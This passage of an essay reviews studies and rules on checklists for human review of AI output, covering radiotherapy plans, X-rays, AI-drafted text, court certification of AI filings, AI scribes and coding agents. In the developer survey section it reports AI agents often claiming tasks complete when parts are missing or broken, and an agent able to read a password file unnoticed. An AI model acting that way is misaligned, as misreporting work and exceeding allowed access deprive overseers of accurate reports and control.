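This exceeds the 49% of students without a list once c is above roughly 0.19. By this formula, even an incomplete list would be worth using, despite the extra time and some misplaced confidence. But the benefit in real practice is less certain. In a 2015 trial by Ely and Graber, listed by AHRQ, primary care physicians used a list of diagnoses with their own patients, and it made no significant difference. *Diagnostic Errors*, a study of surgical trainees, also found no significant difference with such lists.

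### Where the two fields agree on specific items, and where they conflict

The results for code review and ECG reading seem to be opposite. Developers gained a great deal from a short instruction and nothing measurable from specific items, while cardiology residents gained almost nothing from a short instruction and a fair amount from specific items.

The two instructions differed, however. Residents who have just read an ECG already know they are supposed to get it right, so asking them to check it adds little. The developers had been reading for structure and style, and the word "security" gave many of them something else to look for. On this interpretation, the findings on general items are consistent. Neither field's results support an item that only asks for care, but naming a kind of error helps when the reviewer would not otherwise have thought of it.

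The conflict over the more specific items is harder to explain. Irrelevant questions can't be the reason, because the seven-item security list had none and did no better. Expertise may matter, since the residents could recognise each finding once they looked for it, while developers who had never learned that MD5 was broken could not recognise that flaw. The paediatricians' results would fit this explanation, but the tentative evidence from the 2019 ECG trial that lists help novices does not. The conflict may instead be smaller than it looks, because one trial had 16 participants and may have overstated the benefit, and the other could have missed a moderate benefit.

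Results from both fields do favor going back to the material. The developer who returned to the logging code and the clinicians who examined the simulator again found errors they had missed the first time. For the physician with the AI draft, "Is the draft accurate?" resembles the prompt that didn't help the residents. "The medicines and doses in the draft match the patient's chart" specifies a kind of error and where to check for it. Her list also has to cover several unrelated kinds of error in turn, which a single instruction can't easily do. None of these experiments tested a list in that role, because Braz and colleagues planted only one kind of flaw and the ECG readers had only one kind of document to check.

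## Experiments with checklists for checking AI output

Only two published experiments seem to have compared how people review AI output with a checklist and without one. One used radiotherapy plans, the other used X-rays, and together they had 36 participants. No trial from 2025 or 2026 appears to have made the same comparison for AI-written letters, clinical notes or code, so nobody has directly tested a list like the physician's four items. Some newer experiments tested similar aids, either questions that people answer before accepting an AI draft or highlighting that marks doubtful passages.

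### A checklist for radiotherapy plans

To plan radiotherapy for cancer, staff outline the tumour and nearby organs on a CT scan, then calculate radiation beams that deliver the prescribed dose to the tumour and spare the organs. A medical physicist reviews the plan before treatment. The Radiation Planning Assistant, which a team at MD Anderson Cancer Center in Houston is developing, draws the outlines and calculates the beams automatically. Its reviewers, much like a physician checking an AI draft, have to compare the software's output with what a doctor intended.

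In *Development and validation of a checklist*, Nealon, Court and colleagues (2022) wrote a checklist for reviewing an AI tool's output. They took the items from professional guidelines and from a failure modes and effects analysis of the tool, which lists the ways a process can fail and ranks them by severity, frequency and how hard they are to detect. The first version had 90 items, ranging from the patient's details to the dose calculation.

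Eight physicists at the centre reviewed ten plans in their usual way. After a two-week break, they reviewed ten other plans with the list. Each batch contained five planted errors. 80% of the physicists' feedback described the list as too long, and they pointed out that it repeated checks they already did in any plan review. The researchers therefore cut it to 18 items, keeping those about ways the automated tool could fail. They tested this version on 14 senior residents in medical physics, six with the list and eight without it. Each resident reviewed ten plans with five errors.

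| Reviewers | List | Errors caught without it | Errors caught with it | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 physicists | 90 items | 27 of 40 (68%) | 35 of 40 (88%) | 0.02 |
| 14 residents | 18 items | 21 of 40 (53%) | 21 of 30 (70%) | 0.08 |

Nealon and colleagues describe the improvements as 20% and 18%, but these are percentage points. In relative terms, reviewers with a list caught about 30% more errors in the first study and 33% more in the second. The physicists' rate without the list was typical for their profession, since physicists caught 63% and 67% of errors in two earlier studies of plan review that Nealon and colleagues cite.

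### Which errors the list helped with

The physicists improved most on two kinds of error. One was a dose scaled too high or too low, which two of the eight caught without the list and six with it. The other was a treated region that did not match the prescription, which four caught without the list and all eight with it.

If each kind of error appeared once per batch, these two account for the whole net gain of eight detected errors. Detection of the other three kinds (treatment of the wrong side of the body, a missing isocentre, which is the point at which the beams are aimed, and a misplaced reference point) would have stayed at 21 of 24. Isocentre and reference point errors had the highest detection rates in both studies, with or without a checklist. Nealon and colleagues attribute this to the tool's report, which displays them clearly. A checklist item can add little when the error is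 already obvious.

The checklist also did little for people who could not judge the things it listed. None of the eight residents without it noticed that the treated region was wrong, and only one of the six with it did. Nealon and colleagues attributed this to inexperience, since outlines based on lymph node regions are hard to assess by eye. The developers who did not know that MD5 was broken had the same difficulty with an item about secure algorithms.

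### How far to trust the gain

In the first study, every physicist worked without the checklist first and with it second. Practice may therefore explain part of the improvement, although the physicists did not learn which errors they had missed until both rounds were over. The second study avoided this problem by assigning residents at random, but some of those with the checklist dropped out, leaving the groups unequal. If the less patient reviewers left, the results from the remaining six would overstate the checklist's benefit.

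The second study also reports an average that doesn't match its error count. Nealon and colleagues report that residents without the list caught an average of 2.9 errors each, but 21 errors among eight residents is an average of 2.6. An average of 2.9 would mean 23 errors, or 58%, and would narrow the checklist group's lead from about 18 points to about 12.

A more general limitation is that the errors and the items had the same origin. The researchers planted errors that their failure analysis had rated as high-risk, and they had used that analysis to write the list. Coverage was therefore close to complete, which it would not be in a clinic. If a list covers a share c of the errors that occur, and makes no difference to the rest, then:

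overall gain in detection = c × gain on the covered errors

If a checklist covered half of all errors and raised detection of those errors by 20 percentage points, overall detection would rise by only 10 points. The gain would be smaller if reviewers using the checklist paid less attention to errors it didn't cover.

Nealon and colleagues don't report false alarms, so it is unclear whether the list also made reviewers object to sound plans. Their data on time are weak too, because they rely on participants' own estimates. Most participants said that a review took less than half an hour with or without the list, and they reported no change when using it. Carrying out 90 additional checks would probably take physicists longer, so presumably they were already doing many of them or went through some items quickly.

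The short list produced a gain similar to the long one's. Different people used the two lists, so this is not a proper comparison, but it suggests that the 72 items the researchers removed had contributed little. The two studies make it plausible that a list helps trained reviewers find errors that its authors anticipated, but they are too small to show how much it helps.

### Radiographers who saw only correct AI readings

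A checklist can also do harm by making people doubt a correct answer. In *An evaluation of a checklist in musculoskeletal radiographic image interpretation*, McLaughlin, McFadden and colleagues (2024) asked 14 radiographers, with 20 years of experience on average, to diagnose five sets of bone and joint X-rays with the help of an AI heat map showing the area the system had focused on. The radiographers then went through the same sets again with the same AI feedback and a checklist that covered soft tissue, normal variants, bones and joints, and the AI's reading, among other things.

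On the first pass, the radiographers got 51 of 70 diagnoses right (73%). With the list, they got 47 right (67%). Three people did worse, one of them falling from four correct diagnoses to two, and nobody did better. The difference was not statistically significant. When only three people's scores change, all three will move in the same direction by chance a quarter of the time.

All three also became less confident, which fits the idea that the list had made them doubt themselves. Across the whole group, however, confidence rose for six people and fell for six. The experiment had no group that read the X-rays twice without a list, so the second look alone may have changed people's minds.

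The main problem is the choice of X-rays. The AI system agreed with the experts' diagnosis in only 57.1% of cases, little better than chance, but McLaughlin and colleagues used only X-rays that it had read correctly. Any radiographer whom the checklist led to reject the AI's reading therefore made an error. The experiment could measure the harm of added doubt, but not whether the checklist helps radiographers catch the AI's mistakes.

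Even so, the radiographers had made 19 mistakes on the first pass despite having correct advice. The checklist gave them a chance to correct these mistakes, but no one's score improved. Nine of the 14 still rated the checklist as more useful than the AI feedback, and 11 said its section on AI needed improvement.

This harm matters because most AI output that reaches a reviewer may be sound. Suppose that 50 of 1,000 outputs contain an error, and that a checklist raises the detection rate by 20 points, as it did for the physicists. Reviewers would then catch ten more errors. But if the checklist also led them to spoil 1% of the 950 sound outputs, they would introduce nine or ten new ones. Whether the checklist would be worth using depends on how serious each kind of error is, and neither experiment measured both the errors caught and the errors introduced.

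### Checks that reviewers could not carry out

Using a checklist item assumes that the reviewer can tell a right value from a wrong one. Court, Douglas and colleagues (2026) tested this assumption in *Can physics review catch prescription and PTV margin errors*, using a newer prototype of the Radiation Planning Assistant. A person enters the dose and the safety margin around the target, and the software builds the plan from those numbers. A typing mistake therefore produces a plan that is internally consistent but wrong.

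Five physicists from one institution reviewed 20 automated radiotherapy plans for prostate cancer. Two had a dose of 66 gray (the unit of absorbed radiation) instead of the standard 60. Four had a margin of 3 mm on every side instead of 4 mm at the back and 6 mm elsewhere, and one of these also had the wrong dose. The physicists had the clinic's written standards, but not the form on which someone had entered the numbers. They had no special checklist and were free to review the plans in their usual way.

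They did fairly well on the doses. Four of the five noticed the wrong dose in the first ten plans, three noticed the one in the second ten, and nobody objected to a correct dose. Court and colleagues give the overall detection rate as 80%, but their list of cases shows one wrong dose in each batch, which would make the rate 70%.

The margins were a different matter. Two physicists never mentioned them and missed all four errors. The other three caught all four, but they also objected to most of the plans with correct margins:

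| Physicist | Wrong margins caught | Correct margins flagged as wrong |
|---|---|---|
| A | 4 of 4 | 14 of 16 |
| B | 4 of 4 | 11 of 16 |
| C | 4 of 4 | 6 of 16 |
| D and E | 0 of 4 | Did not comment on margins |

These reviewers did check the margin, a three-dimensional shape a few millimetres thick. Two of the physicists measured it by hand, and the third recreated it in other software, which draws margins slightly differently. The mistake mattered because, with the narrow margin, the median dose that reached at least 98% of the correctly defined prostate target fell from 59.0 gray to 56.2, below the required 57.

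Court and colleagues tried to make the error easier to see. In the second ten plans, they included in each target's name whether its margin was standard. They conclude that this made no difference, and suggest that reviewers didn't expect to find such information in a name. A small effect is possible, because the three physicists who checked margins passed 6 of 24 correct ones in the first batch and 11 of 24 in the second. But the patients were different, and the physicists had had more practice by then. In a third round, they added a reference outline 5 mm outside the target to the first ten plans, which did not reduce the false alarms either.

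A "Check the margins" item would probably have made the other two physicists look, but judging by the three who did look, it would also have produced a great many false alarms. Court and colleagues propose a checklist of high-risk items, but they rank it third among their remedies, behind default margins for each hospital and an alert when someone changes them. They have not tested any of these remedies. The physician's item about doses is closer to the prescription check, since she can compare two numbers directly.

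### A step where nobody found the error

*Hazard testing to reduce risk in the development of automated planning tools* (Nealon, Douglas and colleagues, 2023) describes an earlier test of the same tool. The researchers planted errors at three points where a person has to approve something before the software continues. They told participants that they were evaluating how easy the system was to use, and didn't mention that there might be errors.

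At one point, physicists had to upload the outlines of organs and targets, match their names and approve them. The researchers had deleted ten slices from one target outline, which left gaps that anyone scrolling through the scan could see. In the final version of the test, every physicist approved the outlines without noticing the gaps. As a group, they rated their confidence in using the tool at 4 out of 5.

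Several of the physicists said afterwards that outlining was not part of their clinical work, and that they didn't feel comfortable questioning the software or the physicians. The researchers concluded that only people trained to check outlines should do it. That is reasonable, but lack of training was not the only problem. The physicists also saw the step as a chore needed to move the plan along, and they had to read the outlines in a long PDF instead of their usual software. Only a few people took part, and the test can't separate the effects of these problems.

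Five radiation therapists checked CT scans by answering six yes-or-no questions, such as whether the scan belonged to the right patient and whether the image quality was acceptable. Four of them caught all three errors and responded correctly. The fifth pointed out every error aloud and clearly understood the danger, but was distracted and approved all the scans anyway. This differs from the usual worry about checklists, which is that people tick items without looking.

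There was no group without the six questions, so their effect is unknown. At the third point, however, the researchers changed the form between rounds. In the first round, four radiation oncology residents compared treatment requests with the original prescriptions and caught six of eight errors. Two of them missed an error in which lymph nodes to treat, which the form showed in a dense list. After the researchers rearranged the form by left and right side, five new residents caught all ten errors. With so few people, the improvement could be due to chance, but it suggests that a clearer layout may help reviewers catch errors as much as another checklist item would.

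### Questions before accepting an AI-written draft

*An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues, 2026) is the closest thing to a checklist trial for AI-written text. The researchers gave 214 people in the United Kingdom and the United States five writing tasks, such as analysing product reviews or tidying up council meeting minutes. For each task, participants saw an AI-generated plan and a draft that followed it. The researchers had put a mistake into three of the five plans, and it carried over into the draft. One plan contained a wrong step, another lacked an essential step, and the third had irrelevant steps.

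Participants first judged whether the draft was ready to use. They then completed a task that depended on their group, judged the draft again and wrote feedback on it. One group had to pick a step of the plan and say what the AI had assumed in choosing it. Another had to name the most critical step and consider what would happen if it failed. A third did both, and the fourth only clicked a button marked "Proceed".

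People who answered the question about assumptions were more accurate overall than those who answered the one about failure, and they accepted a smaller share of flawed drafts. Ghosh and colleagues recommend the question about assumptions because it had the lowest rate of wrongly accepted drafts. But the evidence that it beats a plain button is weak, because after correction for multiple comparisons, no group differed significantly from the one that answered no questions.

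Ghosh and colleagues' adjusted analysis contradicts their raw figures on two points. It puts the odds of accurate feedback in the assumptions group at less than half those of the group without questions (odds ratio 0.45), although the assumptions group had the highest raw accuracy. It also suggests that flawed drafts were easier to judge than sound ones, the opposite of the raw result. Both reversals would make sense if the statistical model had predicted wrong answers instead of right ones. The paper doesn't explain the discrepancy, so the adjusted figures are best left aside.

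The questions also differed from most checklist items because they had no correct answers and people could answer them without opening the source document. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin, 2026), a review of how people detect false AI output, distinguishes being sceptical of a statement from verifying it, which people may attempt without success. The questions about the plan mainly encouraged scepticism, whereas "Each test result in the draft appears in the chart" requires verification. The result therefore adds to the disappointing findings on general prompts to reflect, such as the SLOW card for diagnosis, but provides little evidence about items that send the reviewer to a source.

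Participants' opinions again did not match their performance. They considered the question about failure more helpful, even though the people who answered it accepted the largest number of flawed drafts.

Blanchard and colleagues find that most cues meant to prompt scrutiny concern features of the output itself, such as its source citations. They say that cues about where AI systems tend to fail are promising, but that the evidence for them is limited. Good checklist items often point out where AI systems tend to fail.

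### Highlighting doubtful passages

A checklist directs reviewers to the same kinds of content in every draft, while software can mark particular passages in each draft. *Nudge Users to Catch Generative AI Errors* (MIT Sloan Management Review, 2024) describes an experiment in which researchers from MIT and the consulting firm Accenture tested this kind of marking. The participants were 140 Accenture research professionals, according to *Enhancing AI accuracy by nudging users to catch generative AI errors* (Chakraborty, 2024).

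Participants had 70 hours to write two short company profiles and could use as much of a supplied ChatGPT text as they liked. One group saw the text unmarked. A second group saw orange marking on statements that might be untrue, and a blue note below the text that listed things the prompt had asked for but the text had left out. A third group also saw purple marking on terms that matched the prompt and reliable sources.

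The group without marking missed 31% more errors than the other two groups in the first profile and 10% more in the second. The effect on omissions was larger. The unmarked group detected 17% of them, compared with 54% for the group that saw errors and omissions marked and 48% for the group that also saw purple marking. The group with purple marking took 43% longer than the unmarked group on the first profile and 61% longer on the second, while the group that saw only errors and omissions marked did not take significantly longer.

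The findings on omissions are the most useful for anyone writing a checklist. Listing the omissions under the text roughly tripled the share that people dealt with, but they still left about half unaddressed. An item such as "The draft asks for whatever the clinician needs to know" gives much less help than such a list, since the reviewer has to work out what is missing.

The researchers also left some errors unmarked on purpose, which could have shown whether people who see some passages marked stop reading the others carefully. The article doesn't report results for those errors separately, so the question remains open, as it does for checklists.

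Afterwards, people in all three groups gave almost the same answer when asked whether they were now more aware of the errors to look for. In Stackpole's *To help improve the accuracy of generative AI, add speed bumps*, Renée Richardson Gosline, the MIT researcher on the study, interprets this as overconfidence. Alternatively, the marking may have helped people with the text on the screen but taught them nothing they could use without it.

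### Colours that show the model's confidence

In the Accenture experiment, people helped produce the marking for a tool that was still hypothetical. Spatharioti, Rothschild and colleagues (2025), in *Effects of LLM-based Search on Decision Making*, used the probability a model assigns to each number it writes, which the model can supply by itself. They asked 120 people to choose between pairs of cars using an AI search tool. The better car was the one with more cargo space for its length.

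One group saw plain answers. For another, numbers to which the model gave a probability of 50% or less appeared in red. A third group saw those in red and the rest in green. On the first two choices, the model was mostly right and the groups did about equally well. On the last choice, its first answer was often wrong:

| What people saw | Correct on the last choice |
|---|---|
| No colours | 26% |
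| Red for low confidence | 53% |
| Red for low and green for high confidence | 58% |

The improvement came largely from people who checked again. In the two groups with colours, 31 people began the last task by asking the tool to compare the two cars directly, and 15 of them asked a meaningful second question, compared with 5 of 24 on the previous task, where the model was right. Of the 19 people without colours who took the same approach on both tasks, only two followed up on either task, and all 19 chose the wrong car at the end. The red marking therefore prompted more checking where it was needed, though about half of the 31 still didn't check.

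The researchers set up conditions that favoured this kind of checking. They gave the model the correct measurements for everything except the first question of the last task, so its errors came with low confidence and a second question produced the right figures. The model was GPT-3, which was already old when the paper appeared. A current model may state a wrong dose with high confidence, and if the tool coloured that dose green, a physician would have a reason not to look it up.

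A checklist doesn't rely on the software to detect its own mistakes. The item about doses applies to every dose in the draft, including those to which the model assigns high confidence, and the physician checks them against a chart that the model did not write. The retrieved source passages in *To Believe or Not To Believe* served a similar purpose, and were a good compromise between speed and accuracy for simple checks. Software that placed the chart's entry next to each dose could save the physician a search and still leave the comparison to her. Nobody seems to have tested this kind of display together with a checklist.

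## What courts, regulators and professions ask reviewers to confirm

Institutions already require people to check AI output, although few experiments have shown which checks work. Some courts list what a person must confirm before filing a document that AI helped write. Official guidance for hospitals relies on clinicians to review AI drafts, and software developers largely choose their own checks. These duties differ in which checks they specify, how much work they take and what record they leave.

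### Court rules read as checklists

The federal appeals court in Denver published new rules on November 20, 2026, and they take effect on January 1, 2027, according to the Tenth Circuit's *FRAP and Local Rules*. One of them covers filings prepared with AI. Lawyers and people who represent themselves may still use AI, but they must certify that a human has checked the result. A Russian legal news agency's report, РАПСИ's *Суд США утвердил правила использования ИИ в судебных документах* (2026), draws on Reuters and the court's materials and gives the main requirements:

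- Every cited authority exists.
- Quotations and citations are accurate.
- The cited decisions support the arguments in the filing.
- The record of the case supports the factual claims.
- The filing follows procedural and ethical rules and has no improper purpose, such as delay.

Reviewers can check the first item by searching a legal database and the second by comparing two texts. The third takes much longer because they have to read the decision and understand the argument.

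Florida's rule is narrower. *AI Regulation Hits Fake Citations Under Florida Rule 2.515* (Mills, 2026) reports that the state's Supreme Court amended Rule 2.515(d)(2) on May 28, 2026. A lawyer who signs a filing now certifies that the cited authorities "exist and are accurately cited". Mills advises lawyers to also check that each authority supports the point, but the rule's wording doesn't clearly require this. Unless a court reads "accurately" broadly, a citation with the right name, volume and page could meet the rule even if the case is about something else.

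Other courts use different wording. The Oklahoma Court of Criminal Appeals' *Rule 1.17 Use of Generative Artificial Intelligence* requires AI-drafted portions to be "verified as accurate by a person responsible for the document". The U.S. District Court for the District of Colorado's *NYW Standing Order Regarding AI Certification* requires everyone who helped draft a filing to sign a certification. Connecticut's judges also require verification of AI-generated evidence, according to Law360's *Connecticut Courts Require Verification Of AI Output In Filings*.

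| Rule | What someone must confirm | What the check takes | What remains in the file |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tenth Circuit | Authorities exist, quotations are accurate, decisions support the arguments | Finding and reading each decision | A certification of human review |
| Florida | Authorities exist and are accurately cited | Finding each authority and comparing the citation | The lawyer's signature |
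| Oklahoma Court of Criminal Appeals | AI-drafted portions are accurate | Not specified | The filing itself |
| Judge's order in Colorado | AI-drafted language is accurate and cited cases are real | Reading the AI's text and finding each case | A certification signed by everyone who drafted |

The Tenth Circuit's list covers some of the mistakes AI makes in legal work better than others. *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records* (Hicks, 2026), written for the nonprofit Free Law Project, distinguishes four. AI may cite a case that doesn't exist, cite a real case for a point it doesn't support, rely on a decision that a court has since overturned, or make a weak argument, for example by conceding something the client could have contested. The Tenth Circuit's items explicitly cover the first two. An overturned decision arguably fails the court's third item, but no item mentions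 checking for later rulings. A needless concession has no citation to look up, so a lawyer could honestly confirm every item about sources and still miss it.

The rules also differ on who may do the checking. The Colorado order accepts a review by the filer "or another human". Mills suggests a second lawyer or an experienced paralegal as an extra reviewer, but Reason's *AI-Generated Briefing Must Be Cite-Checked by Lawyer, Not Just a Paralegal* (2026) says a paralegal's check alone is insufficient. For catching fabricated cases, the reviewer's rank probably matters less than whether they open every case cited.

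### Declaring a check and showing its result

Court certifications consist mainly of attestation items, in which the reviewer declares that she did the check but gives no evidence of it. With an evidence item, she instead records what she found, such as a value, a page number or a quoted line.

An attestation can require very little. The Fifth Circuit, the federal appeals court in New Orleans, considered and then abandoned a certificate with two boxes, whose text the law blog The Volokh Conspiracy reproduced. A lawyer would have ticked one box if no generative AI had helped to draft the document, and the other if a human had reviewed the generated text, "including all citations and legal analysis". A single tick would have covered every case in the brief. The order in Colorado supplies sample certifications that lawyers can copy, and the U.S. Bankruptcy Court for the Southern District of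 California's *Using Generative Artificial Intelligence in Filings* (2025) announced a separate attestation form. These documents record who made the promise but not whether that person opened the cases. Observers in operating rooms found the same gap between completing a checklist and carrying out its checks.

A court can also order a party to produce copies of the authorities it cites. In *Lipe v Albuquerque Public Schools*, a filing of April 4, 2025 cited cases that don't exist and real cases that didn't support the points made. On May 7 the judge ordered the plaintiff to produce copies of the authorities the court could not find. Five days later, her lawyer filed a notice of errors and corrections. The order came after the judge had ruled on the filing, so it exposed the problem too late to save the court the work.

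A duty to show could apply from the start, requiring the filer to link to each authority in a public database and quote the sentence relied on. A fabricated case would have no valid link. If a real case didn't support the point, the judge or the opponent could often see this by comparing the quoted sentence with the argument, though a sentence taken out of context could still mislead them. The filer would have to find the link through their own search, because Mills warns that AI-supplied links can lead to wrong or non-existent pages.

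Software could do part of this work. The Free Law Project's citation tool compares citations with a collection of more than 18 million and flags those it can't find, Hicks writes, but it does not check whether a case supports the point it is cited for. Some flagged citations may be real cases missing from the collection, so a person would have to check them. Evidence items would also make filings longer and take up careful lawyers' time. No one appears to have compared the two kinds of duty in practice.

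### What 2,000 decisions on fabricated material can show

The researcher Damien Charlotin keeps a database, cited by Hicks, of more than 2,000 court decisions worldwide that deal with material AI made up. People without a lawyer account for most of them, and licensed lawyers for over 800. The problem has persisted long after a Manhattan judge sanctioned two lawyers in *Mata v. Avianca* in 2023 for citing cases that ChatGPT had made up.

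The count cannot show whether certification works, because three things determine it:

decisions = filings prepared with AI × share with fabricated material × share of those that a court notices and writes about

If a certification rule halved the share of AI-assisted filings with fabricated material while the number of AI-assisted filings doubled, the number of decisions would stay the same and the rule would look useless. The number could also fall because models produce fewer fake cases, regardless of what courts require.

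It is unclear even whether cases are becoming less common. *10th Circuit addresses AI hallucinations with new human fact-check rule* (Henderson, 2026) reports that Charlotin has seen fewer cases worldwide in 2026 and credits awareness and better models. The National Law Review's *Why AI Disclosure Rules Do Not Stop Hallucinated Citations and What Could* puts the American total at over 1,500 in three years, with over 650 in 2026. Both could be right, since 650 may be fewer than in 2025. Neither figure separates courts that require certification from those that don't. Even if the figures did, a simple comparison of the two groups would mislead if courts adopt such rules after unusually bad experiences.

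A better test would be to look up every citation in random samples of filings from before and after a rule, and from similar courts without one. Software could screen for cases that don't exist, but people would have to read a smaller sample to find real cases cited for the wrong point.

### Official guidance on AI scribes

An AI scribe listens to a consultation and drafts the clinical note. In *Regulating the drafting fiction*, Atiku (2026) analysed 74 official English-language documents that bear on these tools, 13 of them directly about scribes or AI-generated notes. Those 13 treat verification by the clinician as the central safeguard. Across the documents, Atiku contrasts a general duty to review with guidance on specific kinds of error or on automation bias.

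The "drafting fiction" of the title is the idea that AI-generated text remains provisional until a clinician reviews and authenticates it. Atiku argues that the guidance relies on this step but doesn't define it well enough. The guidance includes safety assessments of products and suppliers, but not the support a clinician needs during a consultation to detect an invented or missing detail. A physician told to "review the note" doesn't know whether that means reading it once or comparing each dose with the chart.

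The analysis covers what documents require but not whether anyone complies. Atiku also excluded advice from membership bodies such as the British Medical Association, which do not regulate doctors, and that advice may include more practical instructions.

An authenticated clinical note is even harder to check afterwards than a certified brief. A judge can look up a cited case months later, but nobody can compare a note with the consultation unless the clinic keeps the recording or a transcript. Privacy regulators want organisations to hold no more personal data than they need, which may lead clinics to delete these records. Once they are deleted, the physician's memory is the main evidence of anything said that she did not write down herself.

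### Four questions about 356 notes

In July and August 2024, the University of California, Davis tried a much more specific review. *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI* (Taylor, Jost and colleagues, 2026) reports that 31 physicians used an AI scribe for 7,545 notes and rated 356 of the drafts by answering four questions. Physicians who found an error scored the harm it could cause if uncorrected, from 0 (negligible) to 5 (serious and imminent).

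| What the question asked about | Notes with the error | Scored 4 or 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Something said in the visit that the draft included by accident or attributed wrongly | 33 (9.3%) | 5 |
| Something missing that the physician would have included | 64 (18.0%) | 7 |
| Something false that nobody had discussed | 41 (11.5%) | 9 |
| Content or gaps that could lead to unfair treatment of vulnerable patients | 4 (1.1%) | 2 |

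Nineteen notes (5.3%) had at least one error scored 4 or 5. One draft included an instruction for a patient to start aspirin for ankle pain, which was not the plan. If the rated notes were typical, about 400 of the 7,545 drafts contained an error that serious.

The question about omissions is well designed because the physician can compare the draft with the note she would have written herself. The question about bias is harder to answer from one note. If a scribe recorded pain less fully for some groups of patients, each draft might look acceptable, and only a comparison across many patients would reveal the difference.

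These rates include only the errors that physicians noticed. The physicians rated notes from their own visits, typically about four hours later, and did not systematically check them against a transcript. They also had a small incentive not to report errors, because each report meant answering a further question about severity. The true rates could therefore be higher, although physicians may also have counted some matters of preference as omissions.

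Physicians took a median of 38 seconds to enter their answers, not counting the time spent reading the note. The hospital had asked each of them to rate 20 notes, or 620 in total, but they rated only about 57% of that number, even though they had all volunteered and the hospital sent reminders. Some wrote too few notes to reach 20, but the shortfall still suggests that a clinic would struggle to get four answers for every draft.

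The vendor's software also measured editing in 960 notes. Physicians changed a median of 9% of the words and left 14.9% of the notes untouched. Since 68% of the rated drafts had a perfect quality score, an untouched note is not in itself evidence of neglect. Physicians also edited far more notes than they needed to correct these four kinds of problem, so an edit does not always indicate an error.

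### What clinicians change in a draft

Edits can still help checklist writers decide what to cover. In *What do clinicians edit in ambient AI-drafted clinical documentation?*, Guo, Hu and colleagues (2026) compared the AI drafts and final versions of 200 notes by 73 clinicians at the University of California, Irvine. They coded 713 edited passages, some of them in several categories.

Orders for tests and procedures appeared in 40.0% of the passages, symptoms in 30.3%, medication in 27.3% and diagnoses in 25.9%. In one example, a clinician replaced "one pump" of an epilepsy drug with 500 mg. Swaps between everyday and medical terms appeared in 7.2% of passages, and changes to how certain the text sounded in 4.1%.

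The physician's four items for patient messages include medicines and test results, but a list for clinical notes would also need an item for orders that covers which test, where and when. How often clinicians edit something is only a rough guide to what the list should include, because they often added specialist detail to a statement that was already correct, and a rare wrong dose may do more harm than many vague orders.

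Guo and colleagues sampled only notes that clinicians had edited, so their study includes no drafts that were signed unchanged. It also can't identify errors that survived editing. The flawed drafts that physicians sent unedited in the simulation by Biro and colleagues would not have appeared in such a sample.

### Developers who can't read every line

Software developers now review the actions of AI agents, which carry out tasks by running commands and changing files, as well as code. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 203 developers who use agents. To review code, 63% said they compare the output with the requirements, 56% inspect the diff (a display of the changed lines) and 38% rely on automated tests.

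The first two checks catch different errors. A diff shows only what the agent changed, so it won't show a feature the agent never wrote. The reviewer has to find that gap by checking the work against the requirements, just as a physician has to know what a reply should contain. In the survey, 41% of the developers said that agents often report a task as complete when parts are missing or broken.

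Time is the main obstacle. Of 202 developers, 140 (69%) agreed that line-by-line review cannot keep up with the code that agents produce. About half said it is hard to spot problems in code that looks plausible. A checklist item such as "I have read every changed line" would require most of these developers to promise something they consider impractical.

Some risks don't appear in the code. An agent can read a file of passwords while writing a good program, and only a record of its actions would reveal this. Only 20% of the developers keep or audit such records. Among those who said they carefully review most or all of the code, 61% often approved at least one type of action without looking closely, compared with 67% of the others, a difference that could easily be due to chance. A sign-off on code is therefore poor evidence that anyone supervised the agent's actions.

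All of these figures are developers' own reports, and Wu and colleagues did not aim for a representative sample.

### The dispute over sign-off duties

One argument for certification is that a general duty to check has not been enough. The Tenth Circuit's clerk, Chris Wolpert, told Reuters that lawyers must already verify their filings but that the court keeps seeing breaches, according to InternetUA's *У США юристів можуть зобов’язати перевіряти всі судові документи* (2026). A certification shows people the duty when they file. This could matter most for people without a lawyer, who account for most of the recorded cases and may never have read the court's rules.

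A signature also identifies who must answer for an error, but courts could already do this. In *Moore v. City of Del City*, the Tenth Circuit (2025) ruled against a woman who had misused AI in her filings and named dismissal of her appeal as an alternative sanction. Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Sanctions Lawyer Over AI-Hallucinated Errors* (2026) reports that in February 2026 the same court fined a Maryland lawyer $1,000 over non-existent cases and referred her to the disciplinary authorities.

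Critics conclude that the new rules are redundant. Law Week Colorado's *Rule 11 Is enough* argues that Rule 11, which governs signatures in federal trial courts, already lets judges punish lawyers who don't verify AI-generated filings. An article in The Texas Lawbook made a similar case against the certificate proposed by the Fifth Circuit and warned that it would lead to side disputes. The Fifth Circuit dropped the plan in 2024 after lawyers objected. The National Law Review adds that such requirements don't change how lawyers behave. Yet the sanctions under existing rules show only that courts can punish fabricated citations after the fact. The 2,000 decisions built up while general duties were already in force, so they don't support keeping the rules as they are.

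The more serious objection is that a sign-off duty can shift blame to someone who had no realistic chance of finding the error. This hardly applies to a lawyer who cites a non-existent case, since anyone can check that a case exists for free in minutes. It is a stronger objection when a clinic adopts an AI scribe to save time and then makes the physician responsible for every sentence without setting aside time for checking. Atiku calls for reasonable standards of verification and protected time for review. The survey of developers gives another reason not to rely on responsibility alone. Developers who knew of security or privacy problems with agents were more likely than others to approve actions without a close look (70% against 43%). Knowing about the problems evidently did not make them careful, though they may use agents in riskier ways to begin with.

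A simple time estimate can show whether a duty is fair before anyone signs. If a physician receives 30 AI drafts a day and needs two minutes to check each against the chart, she needs an hour. A clinic that requires her to sign all 30 but schedules ten minutes has in effect decided that she will not check most of them.

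## Checklists that an AI system writes or fills in

A physician who needs an hour to check 30 AI drafts could save some of that time if an AI system wrote her checklist or filled it in. But that system may make the same mistakes as the one that wrote the drafts.

### Who writes the items and who answers them

An AI system can write checklist items for the case at hand and leave a person to answer them. For the nauseous patient's message, it might add "The draft asks whether she could be pregnant", which is more specific than the physician's general item about questions. Items that fit the case can increase coverage. Execution still depends on the physician, who can't build a habit of making the same checks because the items change with every draft.

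With a fixed list, the AI system can answer the items and ask the physician to confirm the answers. What gets checked then depends on whoever wrote the list. The system can answer every item on every draft, however long the list, but it can give an answer without making the check, just as a person can tick a box without checking. If the physician confirms the answers without opening the chart, the only checks are those the system made.

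When the system both writes and answers the checklist items, the checklist can repeat an omission from the draft. For example, a model that left pregnancy out of the draft may also leave it out of the checklist, and the physician will then see a list that looks complete, with every item passed.

### Why similar models may share errors

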